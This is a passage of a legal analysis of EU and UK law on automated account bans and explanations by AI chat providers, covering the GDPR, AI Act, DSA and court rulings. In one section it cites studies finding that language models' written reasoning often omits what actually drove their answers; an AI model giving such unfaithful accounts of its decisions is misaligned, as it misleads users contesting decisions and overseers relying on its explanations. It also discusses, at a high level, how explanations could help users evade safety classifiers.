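The EU's AI Act is the best candidate for an authorising law. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The category is for the most capable models, and a model is presumed to belong to it if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

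A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, helps providers show that they comply. Its safety chapter treats help with chemical and biological weapons as a systemic risk. The chapter's examples of safety measures include filtering a model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and initially limiting access to vetted users.

A provider could therefore argue that the AI Act authorises the chemist's ban by implication. The Act requires the provider to reduce the risk that its model helps someone make a chemical weapon, and banning people who seem to be trying to make one is an obvious way to do so. It would be strange if EU data protection law prohibited such bans.

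The two laws do not conflict. Article 55 requires the provider to reduce a risk but lets it choose how. The provider can refuse the dangerous request, suspend the account and have a member of staff decide whether to ban the user, so no machine has to exclude anyone permanently without human involvement. Article 55 also lacks the safeguards for the banned person that Article 22 requires in a law authorising such a decision.

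The rest of the AI Act supports this reading. Article 2 leaves the GDPR unaffected, and recital 10 confirms that people keep their rights concerning solely automated decisions. Recital 63, which concerns high-risk systems, says the Act should not be understood as providing a legal ground for using personal data unless it specifically does so.

The Act's rules on detecting bias are an example of a specific ground. According to Barczentewicz, the recently agreed amendments let companies use sensitive data to find and correct bias in AI systems. The new Article 4a keeps a "strictly necessary" threshold and supplies the safeguards that the GDPR requires. Legislators thus named the use of data they wanted to permit and attached conditions to it, but they did nothing similar for automatic bans.

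The AI Act's duties can still help a provider show that its interest in monitoring for weapons research is serious, which matters for the ordinary lawful basis. They also support the case for acting quickly. But a provider that bans the chemist automatically should not expect Article 55 to be enough to permit that decision.

### The law on scanning for child abuse material

A temporary EU regulation from 2021 also let email and messaging services voluntarily scan for child sexual abuse material by suspending some of the EU's rules on confidential communications. A 2024 extension moved its end date to 3 April 2026, so providers can rely on it now only if it has been renewed again.

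Even if the regulation were renewed on the same terms, it would probably not cover most chats with an assistant, because it concerned services people use to communicate with each other, not with a machine. A group chat that includes an assistant would be less clear-cut.

The regulation also permitted detection and reporting, but this permission did not extend to permanent bans without human involvement. It required a person to confirm the suspicion before a service reported material not previously identified as abuse, or a suspected attempt to groom a child. A provider that let a classifier make such reports by itself would be claiming more freedom than legislators gave messaging services.

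### Why users can seldom consent freely

The third exception is explicit consent. The person must know what they are agreeing to, have a genuine choice and clearly state that they agree. They must also be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it, without being worse off for it.

If the chemist has to accept automatic bans to open an account, she has no real choice. Under the GDPR, courts must consider whether a company has made a service conditional on consent to processing that the service does not need. The provider could make consent optional, but then people planning to build a weapon would decline or withdraw it, and the safety system would miss most of the people it was designed to stop.

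Consent given through a general tick-box is also unlikely to be specific enough. "We may take automated action to keep our services safe" could cover anything from one blocked reply to a police report. Users cannot sensibly consent to an account flag if the provider keeps its existence and effects secret.

Consent can work for measures that users choose for their own benefit. Someone recovering from a gambling addiction might ask an assistant to block conversations about betting for six months, even if they later change their mind. The provider would have to let them withdraw consent, but it could warn them first or suggest that they wait.

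A programme for vetted researchers is a harder case. Suppose the provider offers the chemist fuller answers about nerve agents in return for closer automated monitoring. Her consent is more credible if she can decline and keep an ordinary account than if she must consent to use the service at all. It is less credible if her job depends on the fuller answers. She would also have to agree specifically to automatic exclusion, because consent to monitoring would not cover it.

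### Conversations about health, sex, religion and politics

The chemist's questions about nerve agents are not sensitive data under the GDPR. But if the classifier also treated her remarks about depression as a sign of dangerous intent, the ban would be based partly on health data, which is sensitive. Article 22(4) would then require her explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest, even if the ban were necessary for the contract.

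Information can count as sensitive data even if it only implies something sensitive. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that publishing the name of a Lithuanian official's partner could reveal sensitive information, because readers could infer the official's sexual orientation from it. In 2024 it treated customers' orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data, even though some customers might have been buying for someone else. Asking an assistant about the side effects of an HIV drug is similar to placing such an order, whether the question concerns the user or a friend.

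A conversation can contain sensitive data without the decision being based on it. If a user mentions his divorce and his antidepressants before asking for working ransomware, a ban for the ransomware request is not based on his health. If the system would still have banned him without the sensitive information, that information probably did not affect the decision. A provider could check this by removing such information from test conversations and comparing the results, although a large model's response can change for reasons that are hard to identify.

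The same separation is not possible in conversations about self-harm, because the risk to the user's health is the reason for acting. For example, a classifier might detect suicidal intent and the system might lock the user out for a week. The GDPR allows the use of health data in an emergency to protect the life of someone who is incapable of consenting, but Article 22(4) does not permit automated decisions on that ground. The user has probably not consented to the lockout, so the provider would need to identify a law that authorises it.

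The provider can still respond to the danger by showing a crisis line number, changing the tone of the assistant's replies or asking a trained person to look at the conversation. The first two are unlikely to be significant decisions in the legal sense, and the third counts as human involvement if that person decides what happens next. The rule on sensitive data therefore mainly restricts automatic actions that take something important away from a person in distress.

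Sexual content is less clear. A user who writes erotic stories about two men may be gay, or may be writing for readers who are. If the provider bans him under a general rule against explicit material, it can say it considered only how explicit the stories were. This defence fails if the classifier scores stories about men more severely than equally explicit stories about a man and a woman. An account score that builds up over months of such stories may also reveal something about his sex life, even if no single story does.

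Religion and politics cause similar difficulties in systems that look for violent extremism. These systems might wrongly flag a student who asks for help translating a militant sermon, or an organiser who wants a fiery speech for a protest. A threat to kill people is a reason to act whatever the belief behind it, but if the classifier reacts to religious vocabulary or a political movement's slogans, the decision may be based on the user's beliefs. A provider can test for this by replacing the religion or party with another, keeping the threat the same and checking whether the score changes.

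The Digital Omnibus would not remove this problem. It includes a new exception for sensitive data that appears incidentally when companies develop and operate AI systems. But Barczentewicz notes that the Council's May version excludes data collected through users' prompts. The June draft also keeps Article 22's own limits on such data.

### When the user is a child

Recital 71 adds that automated decisions of this kind "should not concern a child", but Article 22 contains no such ban. The Working Party concluded that the recital does not ban them absolutely, but recommended that companies not rely, as a rule, on the three exceptions to make such decisions about children. It accepted that some automated decisions might be necessary, for example to protect a child's welfare.

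The welfare argument supports moving an apparent teenager to a version of the assistant with less sensitive content. Its support for a permanent ban is much weaker. A 15-year-old who asks how to make a bomb may be dangerous, curious or trying to impress a friend, and a person who reads the conversation is more likely than an automated system to find out which. The provider can block the answer immediately while a person reviews the conversation.

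A provider often does not know a user's age and has only an estimate from age prediction. But if it restricts content because its system estimates that a user is probably under 18, it would be hard to justify ignoring that estimate before an automatic ban. Sending such cases to a human reviewer would also protect adults whom the system has mistaken for teenagers.

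## What must be explained, and what may be withheld

If a provider relies on the contract exception to ban the chemist automatically, she has the right to contest the ban. She can hardly contest it without knowing that the decision was automated and on what grounds it was made. Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR entitle her to that information, and some of the information they provide for is available even when Article 22 does not apply.

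### What a user can ask for

Articles 13 and 14 require a company to tell people about automated decisions in advance, usually in a privacy notice. Article 15 lets a person ask the company later what it is doing with their data, and the company normally has a month to answer. Under all three articles, the company must disclose that it makes Article 22 decisions, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and explain the decisions' significance and likely consequences for the person.

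A vague privacy notice does not meet the duty to inform people in advance. In March 2022 the Swedish regulator fined Klarna, a payments company and bank whose notice listed the types of data behind its automated credit decisions. According to Mike, the regulator also expected Klarna to describe the circumstances that always lead to a refusal. By that standard, a chat provider should do more than disclose that automated systems help enforce its rules. If uploading a known abuse image always closes an account, the provider should state that in its notice.

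Article 15 also entitles people to a copy of their personal data, whether or not anyone has made an automated decision about them. *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG en het beroep op gerechtvaardigde belangen* (Irion, Leerssen and Metikoš, 2025) points out that this includes a company's own assessments of a person, the results of its algorithms, and log files. People do not have to give a reason for asking. A user can therefore request the flags and scores on her account even if a member of staff genuinely decided to ban her. The copy might include a label such as "chemical weapons: high" without the reason for it.

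### The dispute over a right to an explanation

In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR gives people no right to an explanation of an individual decision. They read it as requiring only an explanation of how the system works in general.

The case against a right to have a particular decision explained rests on the text of the GDPR. The words "an explanation of the decision reached" appear only in recital 71, which is not binding. Companies must provide the information in Articles 13 and 14 before they have decided anything, so it cannot include the reasons for a particular decision. Article 15 repeats the wording of those articles, including "envisaged" consequences, which suggests that it does not cover those reasons either.

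Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year that information is "meaningful" only if it means something to the person who receives it and helps them use their other rights. They also doubted that the two kinds of explanation could be separated, because someone who knows how a system treats each piece of data, and what data it had about them, can often work out why it reached its result.

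The disagreement matters to the chemist because she cannot contest the ban without knowing which of her conversations caused it. She would learn from a general explanation only that the provider scans conversations for signs of weapons research, which she could have guessed.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The CJEU largely settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman, anonymised as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, the agency told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that showed very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

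In 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had not given CK a proper explanation. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing that decision, thought the agency had already done enough, so CK went to the Vienna administrative court, which had to work out what the agency was required to tell her. The court's expert wanted the agency to disclose the data it had used, the formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different people received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the agency's answer.

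The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. The Court reasoned that people are entitled to this information mainly so that they can give their view and contest the decision, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it. It cited recital 71 but based the right on Article 15, which is binding. The ruling is much closer to Selbst and Powles's position than to that of Wachter and her colleagues.

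The Court suggested that the agency might satisfy the duty by telling CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. A useful answer might have been that she would have passed if she had lived at her address two years longer. Giving her the formula or a detailed description of every step would not have been enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

The judgment does not settle whether the right extends beyond Article 22 decisions, a question the Uber ruling raised. Article 15 requires information about the logic "at least in those cases", and Mike reports that national courts disagree about what that phrase means.

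The right may also be less useful in practice than it sounds. Mike cites Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale's warning about a "transparency fallacy", in which people appear to have a remedy but gain no real protection. An explanation does not restore an account, so its value depends on whether somebody will consider the user's reply.

### Who decides what is secret?

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its trade secrets prevented it from telling CK any more. Under EU law, information is a trade secret only if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights of a provider's classifier should easily meet this test. A language model's instructions on what to look for may also meet it. The record of one user's flags probably does not, since it would be of little use to a competitor.

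Even a real trade secret is not automatically exempt from disclosure. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the regulator or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides what the person may see. National law also cannot settle this balance in advance. datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* treats as unlawful, after the CJEU's judgment, an Austrian rule that generally excluded access where it would endanger a business secret.

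Mondaq expects questions about when companies must consult the regulator and how much work this will create. The burden on a chat provider's regulator could be heavy. If a provider received 100,000 requests a year and claimed secrecy in 1%, the regulator would have 1,000 files to examine. The practical answer is probably for providers to write explanations that contain no secrets, and for regulators and courts to examine the withheld material when a user complains.

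A good explanation will seldom reveal a trade secret. Irion and colleagues cite an August 2025 ruling by Austria's highest administrative court, which found that explaining how a credit agency had used someone's data would not necessarily disclose its scoring formula. However, a Dutch appeal court allowed a company to rely on trade secrets to restrict information about who had received someone's data, according to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2025). That information would have revealed the company's customers, which would be useful to a competitor.

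### What the judges found in X's notes

In Mekić's dispute with Twitter, now X, a court checked the company's claims of secrecy line by line. X keeps a chronological record, called Guano, of the actions it takes on each account. After the district court ordered it to give Mekić his data, X released his Guano notes with large parts blacked out and appealed. MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026) reports that he had received only about 10% of his data.

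The Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the unredacted notes itself and ruled on 14 April 2026 (ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2026:961). ICTRecht reports the court's findings for each kind of material.

| What X wanted to withhold | What the court found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Content moderation labels, such as "not suitable for work" | X could not explain why showing them to Mekić would help anyone get round its systems | Disclose |
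| Advertising labels | They showed a level of reliability and revealed nothing about the system's logic | Disclose |
| Spam filter labels | There were few, some were outdated, and X had not shown a concrete risk | Disclose |
| Account security data | Mekić already knew most of it | Disclose |
| Technical data | X offered only generalities | Disclose |
| Names of staff | They were other people's personal data, and Mekić did not want them | Withhold |
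| Exact times of automated actions | They could show how quickly X's systems respond, which could help people who run bots | Give the day only |

X lost wherever it relied on a general fear that people would misuse the information. The court let it withhold timestamps because it could explain what an abuser would learn from them and how that would help the abuser. Mekić still got the day of each action, which was enough for his needs.

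In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*, the Dutch state secretary for justice, van Bruggen (2026), told parliament that the ruling applied Article 15 to particular facts and did not reinterpret it. She accepted that companies can successfully refuse access only in exceptional circumstances. This seems right, and it means another company could win on the same kind of data with better evidence. The analogy with chat assistants is also limited. Mekić wanted the notes about his own account, and the district court had observed that he had not asked for the algorithm and had no right to it. A user who wants to know why a classifier scored her conversation highly is asking for something between such notes and the algorithm.

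### Would explanations help people evade the rules?

Providers have a serious reason to be cautious about giving the kind of explanation that the Court of Justice suggested for CK, which tells people what would have changed the result. When a credit agency gives this explanation, it usually encourages harmless behaviour, such as paying bills on time. But it is the riskiest kind for a chat provider to give about a safety layer, because telling a malicious user which change would have let a request through shows that user how to get past the classifier.

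In an opinion supporting Mekić's position, Irion and colleagues considered this danger small in his case. The notes recorded what X's systems had done, but not how they reached their conclusions. Nobody was surprised that X monitors the Dutch word for child pornography. Working out how a modern detector behaves takes many tests, and the detector may change before anyone finishes. A company can also require proof of identity when it doubts who is asking, which abusers who hide behind false names may be unwilling to give.

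These points apply unevenly to chat assistants. Users can already test a classifier by sending messages and seeing which ones the assistant refuses, so explaining a single refusal adds little to what they can learn. But users often cannot see account flags, and explaining one might reveal that the provider has connected conversations the user had tried to keep apart. The researchers accept that the risk grows as a person asks for more detail about how a system reached its decision.

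They also argue that the GDPR requires companies to design their systems so that people can exercise their rights. Otherwise, a company could escape scrutiny by building a detector so fragile that any disclosure would break it. Fragility therefore shouldn't be accepted automatically as an excuse. But if a fragile classifier is the best available protection against a biological weapon, exposing it would endanger the public, so the seriousness of the harm has to count as well. That seriousness varies greatly. According to X's figures, which the researchers cite, only 1,506 of about 4.5 million moderation actions in the Netherlands over six months concerned suspected breaches of the law. The rest enforced X's own rules, mostly against spam and manipulation.

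A provider may sometimes be able to refuse a request made in bad faith. According to Goodwin's *Weaponising Access Rights* (2026), the Court of Justice held on 19 March 2026 that a company can, in certain circumstances, reject even a person's first access request as excessive, for example if it is part of an attempt to create a compensation claim. The same principle might apply to an organised group that requests explanations from hundreds of accounts to map a classifier. The provider would have to prove the abuse, and a single request from a banned user who gives no reason would not be enough.

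### Is the model's stated reason the real one?

A classifier built on a language model takes a rule and a conversation and returns a score with a sentence of justification. The provider could forward that sentence to the user as an explanation, but the model generates it in the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that it describes what produced the score. A justification written after the score cannot have influenced it, and reasoning written before the score may affect it but still leave out something that mattered.

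Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested how often models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's about 39%.

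*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) compared a model's account of its work with its internal activity. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one internal pathway estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the 1.

Both studies show that a plausible reason is poor evidence of what drove the result. They used older models and did not test safety classifiers, so their figures do not show how often such a classifier would give a misleading reason. A misleading reason is also a legal problem, because the Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure and principles *actually* applied. Suppose the stated reason for flagging the chemist is that she asked about nerve agents, when her remarks about her religion had raised the score past the threshold.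 She would waste her appeal explaining her job, and nobody would discover that the provider had used sensitive data.

Mike discusses techniques that estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a result, but they too are approximations and can omit important parts of the logic. He also cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that important decisions should use models that people can understand from the start. That advice suits a credit score with twenty factors better than free text. Simple systems can also be wrong, as the keyword detector in Mekić's case showed.

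A provider can learn more reliably what caused a flag by changing the input and rerunning the classifier than by reading the model's explanation. It might use the same method to check whether sensitive data influenced the result. If the chemist's flag disappears when the provider removes one conversation, that conversation made a difference, whatever the model wrote about it.

Testing the removal of one conversation at a time can miss conversations that affect the result only in combination. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a provider flags accounts whose recent conversations total at least 2.5 points. Five of the chemist's conversations score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3, a total of 3.1. Removing any one of the first three lifts the flag. Removing either of the last two does not, but removing both brings the total down to 2.4 and lifts it. A language model may also give the same text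 slightly different scores on different runs, so the provider should repeat borderline tests.

### Two notices for the same account

Suppose that the provider flags the chemist's account instead of banning her. For 30 days the assistant refuses most of her questions about toxic chemicals, which prevents her from using it for much of her work. The provider could send her this notice:

> We have detected activity on your account that may breach our usage policies. We may limit some features to keep our services safe. We cannot discuss how our safety systems work. If you believe this is a mistake, you can contact support.

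The notice is inadequate because it does not give her enough information to write a sensible reply. It omits the rule, the conversations, the restriction and how long it lasts. It also omits that the decision was automatic and that she can have a person review it. The refusal to discuss safety systems extends even to facts that would not help anyone evade them. The text is easy to send because it would also fit a spammer, a fraudster or someone whose account had been stolen, but for the same reason it does not explain the decision about her.

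A better notice would be only a little longer:

> On 3 November an automated system flagged your account. No person has reviewed the flag. Until 3 December, our assistant will refuse most questions about toxic chemicals, including some that it would answer for other users. The system looks for signs that someone is trying to make or use a chemical weapon, which our rules forbid. It flagged you because of three conversations about how nerve agents break down, on 21 October, 28 October and 2 November. You can open them below. When we repeated the check without them, the system did not flag your account. We have left out your score and the level at which we act, because people could use them to adjust harmful requests until they pass. You can ask a data protection authority or a court to review this. If you had a legitimate reason for these questions, such as your job, please reply. A member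 of staff who understands chemistry and can remove the flag will read your answer and the three conversations within two working days.

This lets the chemist respond by explaining that she develops sensors and attaching a letter from her employer. The sentence about repeating the check follows the Court's suggestion of describing what would have changed the result, but it refers to whole conversations and doesn't indicate how to reword them. An invented assurance would be worse than none, so the provider must actually have run that check.

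The notice leaves out the score, the threshold, the phrases that counted most, the exact times and the model's own justification. The first three would most help someone trying to evade the classifier. The exact times could reveal how quickly the system reacts, which the Amsterdam court accepted as a reason for withholding information in Mekić's case. The notice omits the model's justification because it may be wrong.

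The provider can more easily defend leaving the score out of a notice than refusing to disclose it at all. The score is her personal data, so if she asks for a copy under Article 15, the provider will need a concrete reason to withhold it. The provider might offer a range such as "high", much as X could give the day of an action instead of the exact time. Whether a court would accept that depends on what the precise number would reveal.

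Even the better notice would alert a user who really was researching a weapon, and that user might open another account or move to a different assistant. Article 23 of the GDPR lets EU or national law restrict people's information rights for purposes such as protecting others, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. A provider cannot create such an exception in its own terms. Unless a law allows the provider to stay silent, the risk of alerting a few dangerous users does not justify keeping every flagged user uninformed.

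## Similar rights in other laws

Under the GDPR, the chemist has a right to an explanation only because the ban was solely automated and serious enough. Other laws attach similar rights to different conditions, so the same ban can entitle her to reasons and a human review in one country and to neither in another. The outcome depends on what triggers the right under each law, whether the provider must give a reason, whether a person must review the decision, and whether the law covers chat assistants at all.

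### Reasons and complaints under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, regulates companies that carry or store other people's information online. Article 17 covers hosting services, which store information at their users' request. If a hosting service considers a user's content illegal or contrary to its terms and therefore removes or hides it, stops payments, or suspends or closes the service or the account, it must give the user a statement of reasons.

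The statement must describe the restriction, the facts behind it, the law or contract term the service relied on, and the ways to challenge it. It must also disclose whether automated systems found the content or took the decision. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) summarised these duties in its draft *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025).

Article 17 applies whether a person or a machine made the decision, and the effect does not have to be serious. It also protects companies, which have no rights of their own under the GDPR. That gap made the freelance developer's case difficult if her employer held the account. Under Article 17, the employer could demand reasons for the ban in its own name if a coding assistant counts as a hosting service.

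Whether Article 17 applies depends largely on why the provider acted. It covers a ban for prompts that break the rules, because prompts are information that the user provided. It does not cover moving an adult to the version for teenagers, because estimating someone's age is different from finding that their content was illegal or against the terms. A single refusal probably falls outside Article 17 too, because the assistant withholds its own answer and leaves the user's prompt in place. It is less clear whether rerouting and stricter filters are covered. Article 17 includes partial suspensions of a service, and a user could argue that losing the stronger model is one, but the provider could reply that every user's service has some limits.

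Article 20 adds a right to complain free of charge for at least six months after the decision. It applies only to online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread users' information to the public. A platform must decide complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. Article 20 would therefore give a right to human review to a user whom a moderator bans after an honest mistake, although Article 22 of the GDPR does not.

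"Supervision" may be a weaker requirement than human intervention under the GDPR. A platform could read it as allowing staff to oversee a system that prepares most of the answers. But the ban on solely automated decisions makes it hard to leave a complaint entirely to a language model.

### The ruling on Mekić's hidden account

On 5 July 2024, a day after its ruling on Mekić's personal data, the Amsterdam district court decided his separate claim under the DSA. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA’s first shadow banning case*, believes this was the first ruling on shadowbans and Article 17.

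Mekić represented himself in the European small claims procedure, which is for claims of up to €5,000. He asked for $1.87, the share of his X Premium subscription that covered the days of the restriction. X replied that being findable through its search was not an essential part of the service and that its terms allowed it to change features. The court refused to apply that clause, because EU consumer law prohibits terms that let a company suspend its service without a valid reason. It also observed that Mekić's roughly 20,000 followers were a small fraction of X's 64 million users, which suggested that being visible to non-followers mattered.

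X had an even weaker case under Article 17, which expressly covers restrictions of visibility, so the court easily applied it to an account that had disappeared from search suggestions. It found that X's late answers did not meet the article's requirements, because a platform must give its reasons without waiting for the user to ask. The court awarded Mekić the $1.87 but did not order another explanation, because he had received one during the case.

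X also argued that explaining so many restrictions would be disproportionate. Leerssen has raised the same concern, since platforms moderate on an enormous scale and giving reasons can help spammers and criminals avoid detection. But Article 17 has only narrow exceptions, for misleading commercial content and for law enforcement, and the judge found no legal ground for a general exception. The GDPR is more flexible, and in the later appeal about Leerssen's data, X persuaded the court to let it withhold the exact times of its automated actions.

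A user can discover a search restriction by searching for the account. Leerssen points out that subtler restrictions, such as showing a post to fewer people, are much harder to prove. Users of chat assistants have the same difficulty, because they have no simple way to check whether the filters on their account are stricter than everyone else's.

### Why the Act's coverage of chat assistants is disputed

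These rights help a banned chat user only if the assistant is a hosting service or an online platform. Both categories cover services that handle information from users, but an assistant writes its own answers, so a provider can argue that it is a party to the conversation and not an intermediary. The user can reply that storing prompts, uploaded files and conversations for users to return to looks like hosting. The provider's best answer is that this storage is incidental to generating text. The user's argument seems stronger for a service that keeps files and conversations for years than for one that deletes everything when the user closes the window.

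Features that let users publish a conversation for anyone to read are easier to classify, because the provider stores users' information and shares it with the public, as an online platform does. But the DSA exempts a public feature that is minor and purely ancillary to another service, so a single sharing button may not be enough for Article 20 to apply.

In February 2026, Anthropic accepted that "some aspects" of Claude.ai fall within the Digital Services Act (DSA), but the overview of its transparency report does not name them. Anthropic describes Claude's trained refusals as protections that also apply to parts of the service outside the Act. For the services inside the Act, it mentions user reports, its search supplier's blocking of illegal web addresses, and action against accounts. If this division is right, users might have DSA rights when their accounts are banned, but not when Claude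 refuses a request.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, according to its publication *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The category covers search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to fundamental rights, minors and users' well-being.

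The Commission earlier took a more cautious view, that large AI models could fall under the Act if they were part of another service it had already designated, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*. It has now designated ChatGPT itself because ChatGPT responds to users' questions, including by searching the web, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU*.

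The designation still leaves the status of ordinary conversations open. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that it is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because most people know it as a chat that may or may not search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare it to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. They think the chat function might nonetheless be a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess.

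Classifying a service as a search engine also gives a banned user limited help, because the extra duties in the Act's strictest tier concern matters such as risk assessments, audits and researchers' access to data. Articles 17 and 20 apply to hosting services and online platforms, and the Act requires a case-by-case assessment of whether a search engine is also a hosting service. Someone whom OpenAI bans in February 2027 could therefore be using a service in the strictest tier and still have to argue that OpenAI owes her a statement of reasons.

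She would have a better argument under Article 14, which covers every intermediary, including search engines. It requires the company to describe in its terms of service how it moderates content, including its use of algorithms and human review, and to consider users' fundamental rights when it enforces those terms. But Article 14 doesn't require the company to tell her why it banned her.

### How the Act and the GDPR fit together

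Users can rely on both the DSA and the GDPR when both laws protect them. When two laws conflict, the later and more specific one would normally prevail, but the DSA excludes this result by applying "without prejudice" to the GDPR. Wünschelbaum, in *Without Prejudice to What?*, objects that the phrase does not explain how both laws can govern the same processing. The EDPB wrote Guidelines 3/2025 to explain this for the DSA.

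In its September 2025 draft, the EDPB treated automated content removal as a possible Article 22 decision, even when a person is involved, if that person "draws strongly" on the system's recommendation. The Board took this phrase from the SCHUFA case and applied it to moderators. The standard is hard to meet for a reviewer who sees a classifier's score first. The Board also thought that suspending people for abusive behaviour was likely to affect their rights significantly, which supports treating many chat account suspensions the same way.

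The draft warned that even a low error rate produces many mistakes on a large service. EDRi (2025) welcomed this warning. The EDPB's (2026) consultation report says other respondents objected to applying Article 22 to the automated removal of illegal content. Companies and business associations sent 18 of the 33 responses.

The final version of the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) still treats recommender systems as possible Article 22 decisions. The most important change for safety systems is to the exception for decisions authorised by law. The final text recognises content moderation as a substantial public interest and treats the DSA as supplying the safeguards that such a law must contain. The EDPB had already said in the draft that the DSA's procedure for handling reports contains suitable safeguards. Recognising content moderation as a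 substantial public interest matters for sensitive data because Article 22(4) accepts a law serving such an interest in place of explicit consent.

This change probably does not give providers the authorising law they lacked in the chemist's case. It appears in the part of the guidelines on "notice and action", the procedure in which someone reports illegal content and a hosting service decides what to do. The provider's own classifier flagged the chemist without anyone reporting her, and her questions were not illegal content, even if the provider thought they broke its terms.

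The DSA's safeguards are also incomplete for a hosting service that is not an online platform, because Article 20 does not require such a service to offer complaint handling supervised by staff. A provider that considers its assistant to be outside the DSA can hardly rely on the Act to authorise its bans.

Article 18 of the DSA requires a hosting service to inform the authorities if it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. But according to recital 56, which the EDPB quoted in its draft, the Act does not provide a legal basis for profiling users to find possible crimes. A provider might therefore have to report a threat it has seen, but need another legal basis for the system that searches for threats.

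The EDPB also softened its advice on age estimates. The draft told platforms not to permanently store a user's age or age range after estimating it. The final version says they should not do so on the basis of the DSA's child-protection rule alone, which leaves room for other legal grounds. A provider that could never store the result would have to keep estimating the same person's age. But if it stores a mistaken estimate that an adult is a minor, the flag on the account can restrict every later conversation.

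### Why the AI Act's right to an explanation misses most safety actions

Article 86 of the AI Act looks like the right a banned chat user needs. It entitles people to a clear and meaningful explanation of the role an AI system played in a decision about them, and of the decision's main elements. The decision does not have to be solely automated, so the chemist would not lose the right just because a member of staff had banned her after reading a classifier's score.

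She would lose it because Article 86 covers only the high-risk systems listed in an annex to the Act, apart from those used in critical infrastructure. The list includes AI for recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring, welfare benefits, policing and border control, but not for enforcing the rules of a chat service, however serious the effect on the user. Article 86 also requires a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

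A few safety actions come closer to being covered by the list, which includes some systems that infer protected characteristics from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. Estimating a user's age from a selfie might qualify, but predicting it from the topics they discuss would not. The list also includes emotion recognition, but only from biometric data. A classifier that detects distress in a user's voice could therefore be high-risk, while one that analyzes the same words as text is not.

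A safety layer can fall under the AI Act's list of high-risk uses if another organisation uses its results for a purpose other than safety. If an employer used an assistant's flags to evaluate its staff and then dismissed someone, the decision would concern employment, which is on the list. The employee would have to ask the employer for an explanation, because Article 86 places the duty on the organisation that uses the system.

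Article 86 does not give a right to human review. Its right to an explanation applies only where other EU law does not already provide one, so the GDPR remains the first place to look when a decision is solely automated. Article 86 is most useful when a person made the final decision but an algorithm was important to it, a situation in which the Uber ruling left people without a right to an explanation.

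### The UK permits most automated decisions

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. A company may now make most significant decisions automatically without needing a contract, an authorising law or explicit consent. It still needs an ordinary lawful basis for using the data, and it must provide safeguards.

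Article 22C requires the company to give the person information about the decision and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. If the chemist lived in Manchester, she could not object that her automatic ban was unnecessary for the contract. She would have to argue that the company had told her too little, or that nobody with the power to restore her account had considered her reply. The UK rule is therefore much less useful for preventing automatic bans, but nearly as useful for reversing a particular one.

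The definition of a significant decision has changed little. In its draft guidance, the ICO gives the example of a bank that automatically freezes an account because of possible fraud. It considers that this can be significant because it affects the customer's finances, even though the freeze may be temporary. Automatically suspending a chat assistant account that someone needs for paid work is reasonably comparable, although most people can go without a chat assistant for longer than without their money.

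Article 22B still restricts significant automated decisions based even partly on sensitive data. A company may make such a decision if the person has explicitly consented. Otherwise, the decision must be necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law, and must also serve a substantial public interest. If the chemist's remarks about depression raised her score, the restriction would apply even if her questions about nerve agents counted for more.

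UK law sets out specific public interest conditions, including one for safeguarding people at risk. A provider that automatically locks out a suicidal user may therefore find a suitable condition more easily than in the EU. It would still have to show that the lockout was necessary for the contract or that a law permitted it, and both are doubtful.

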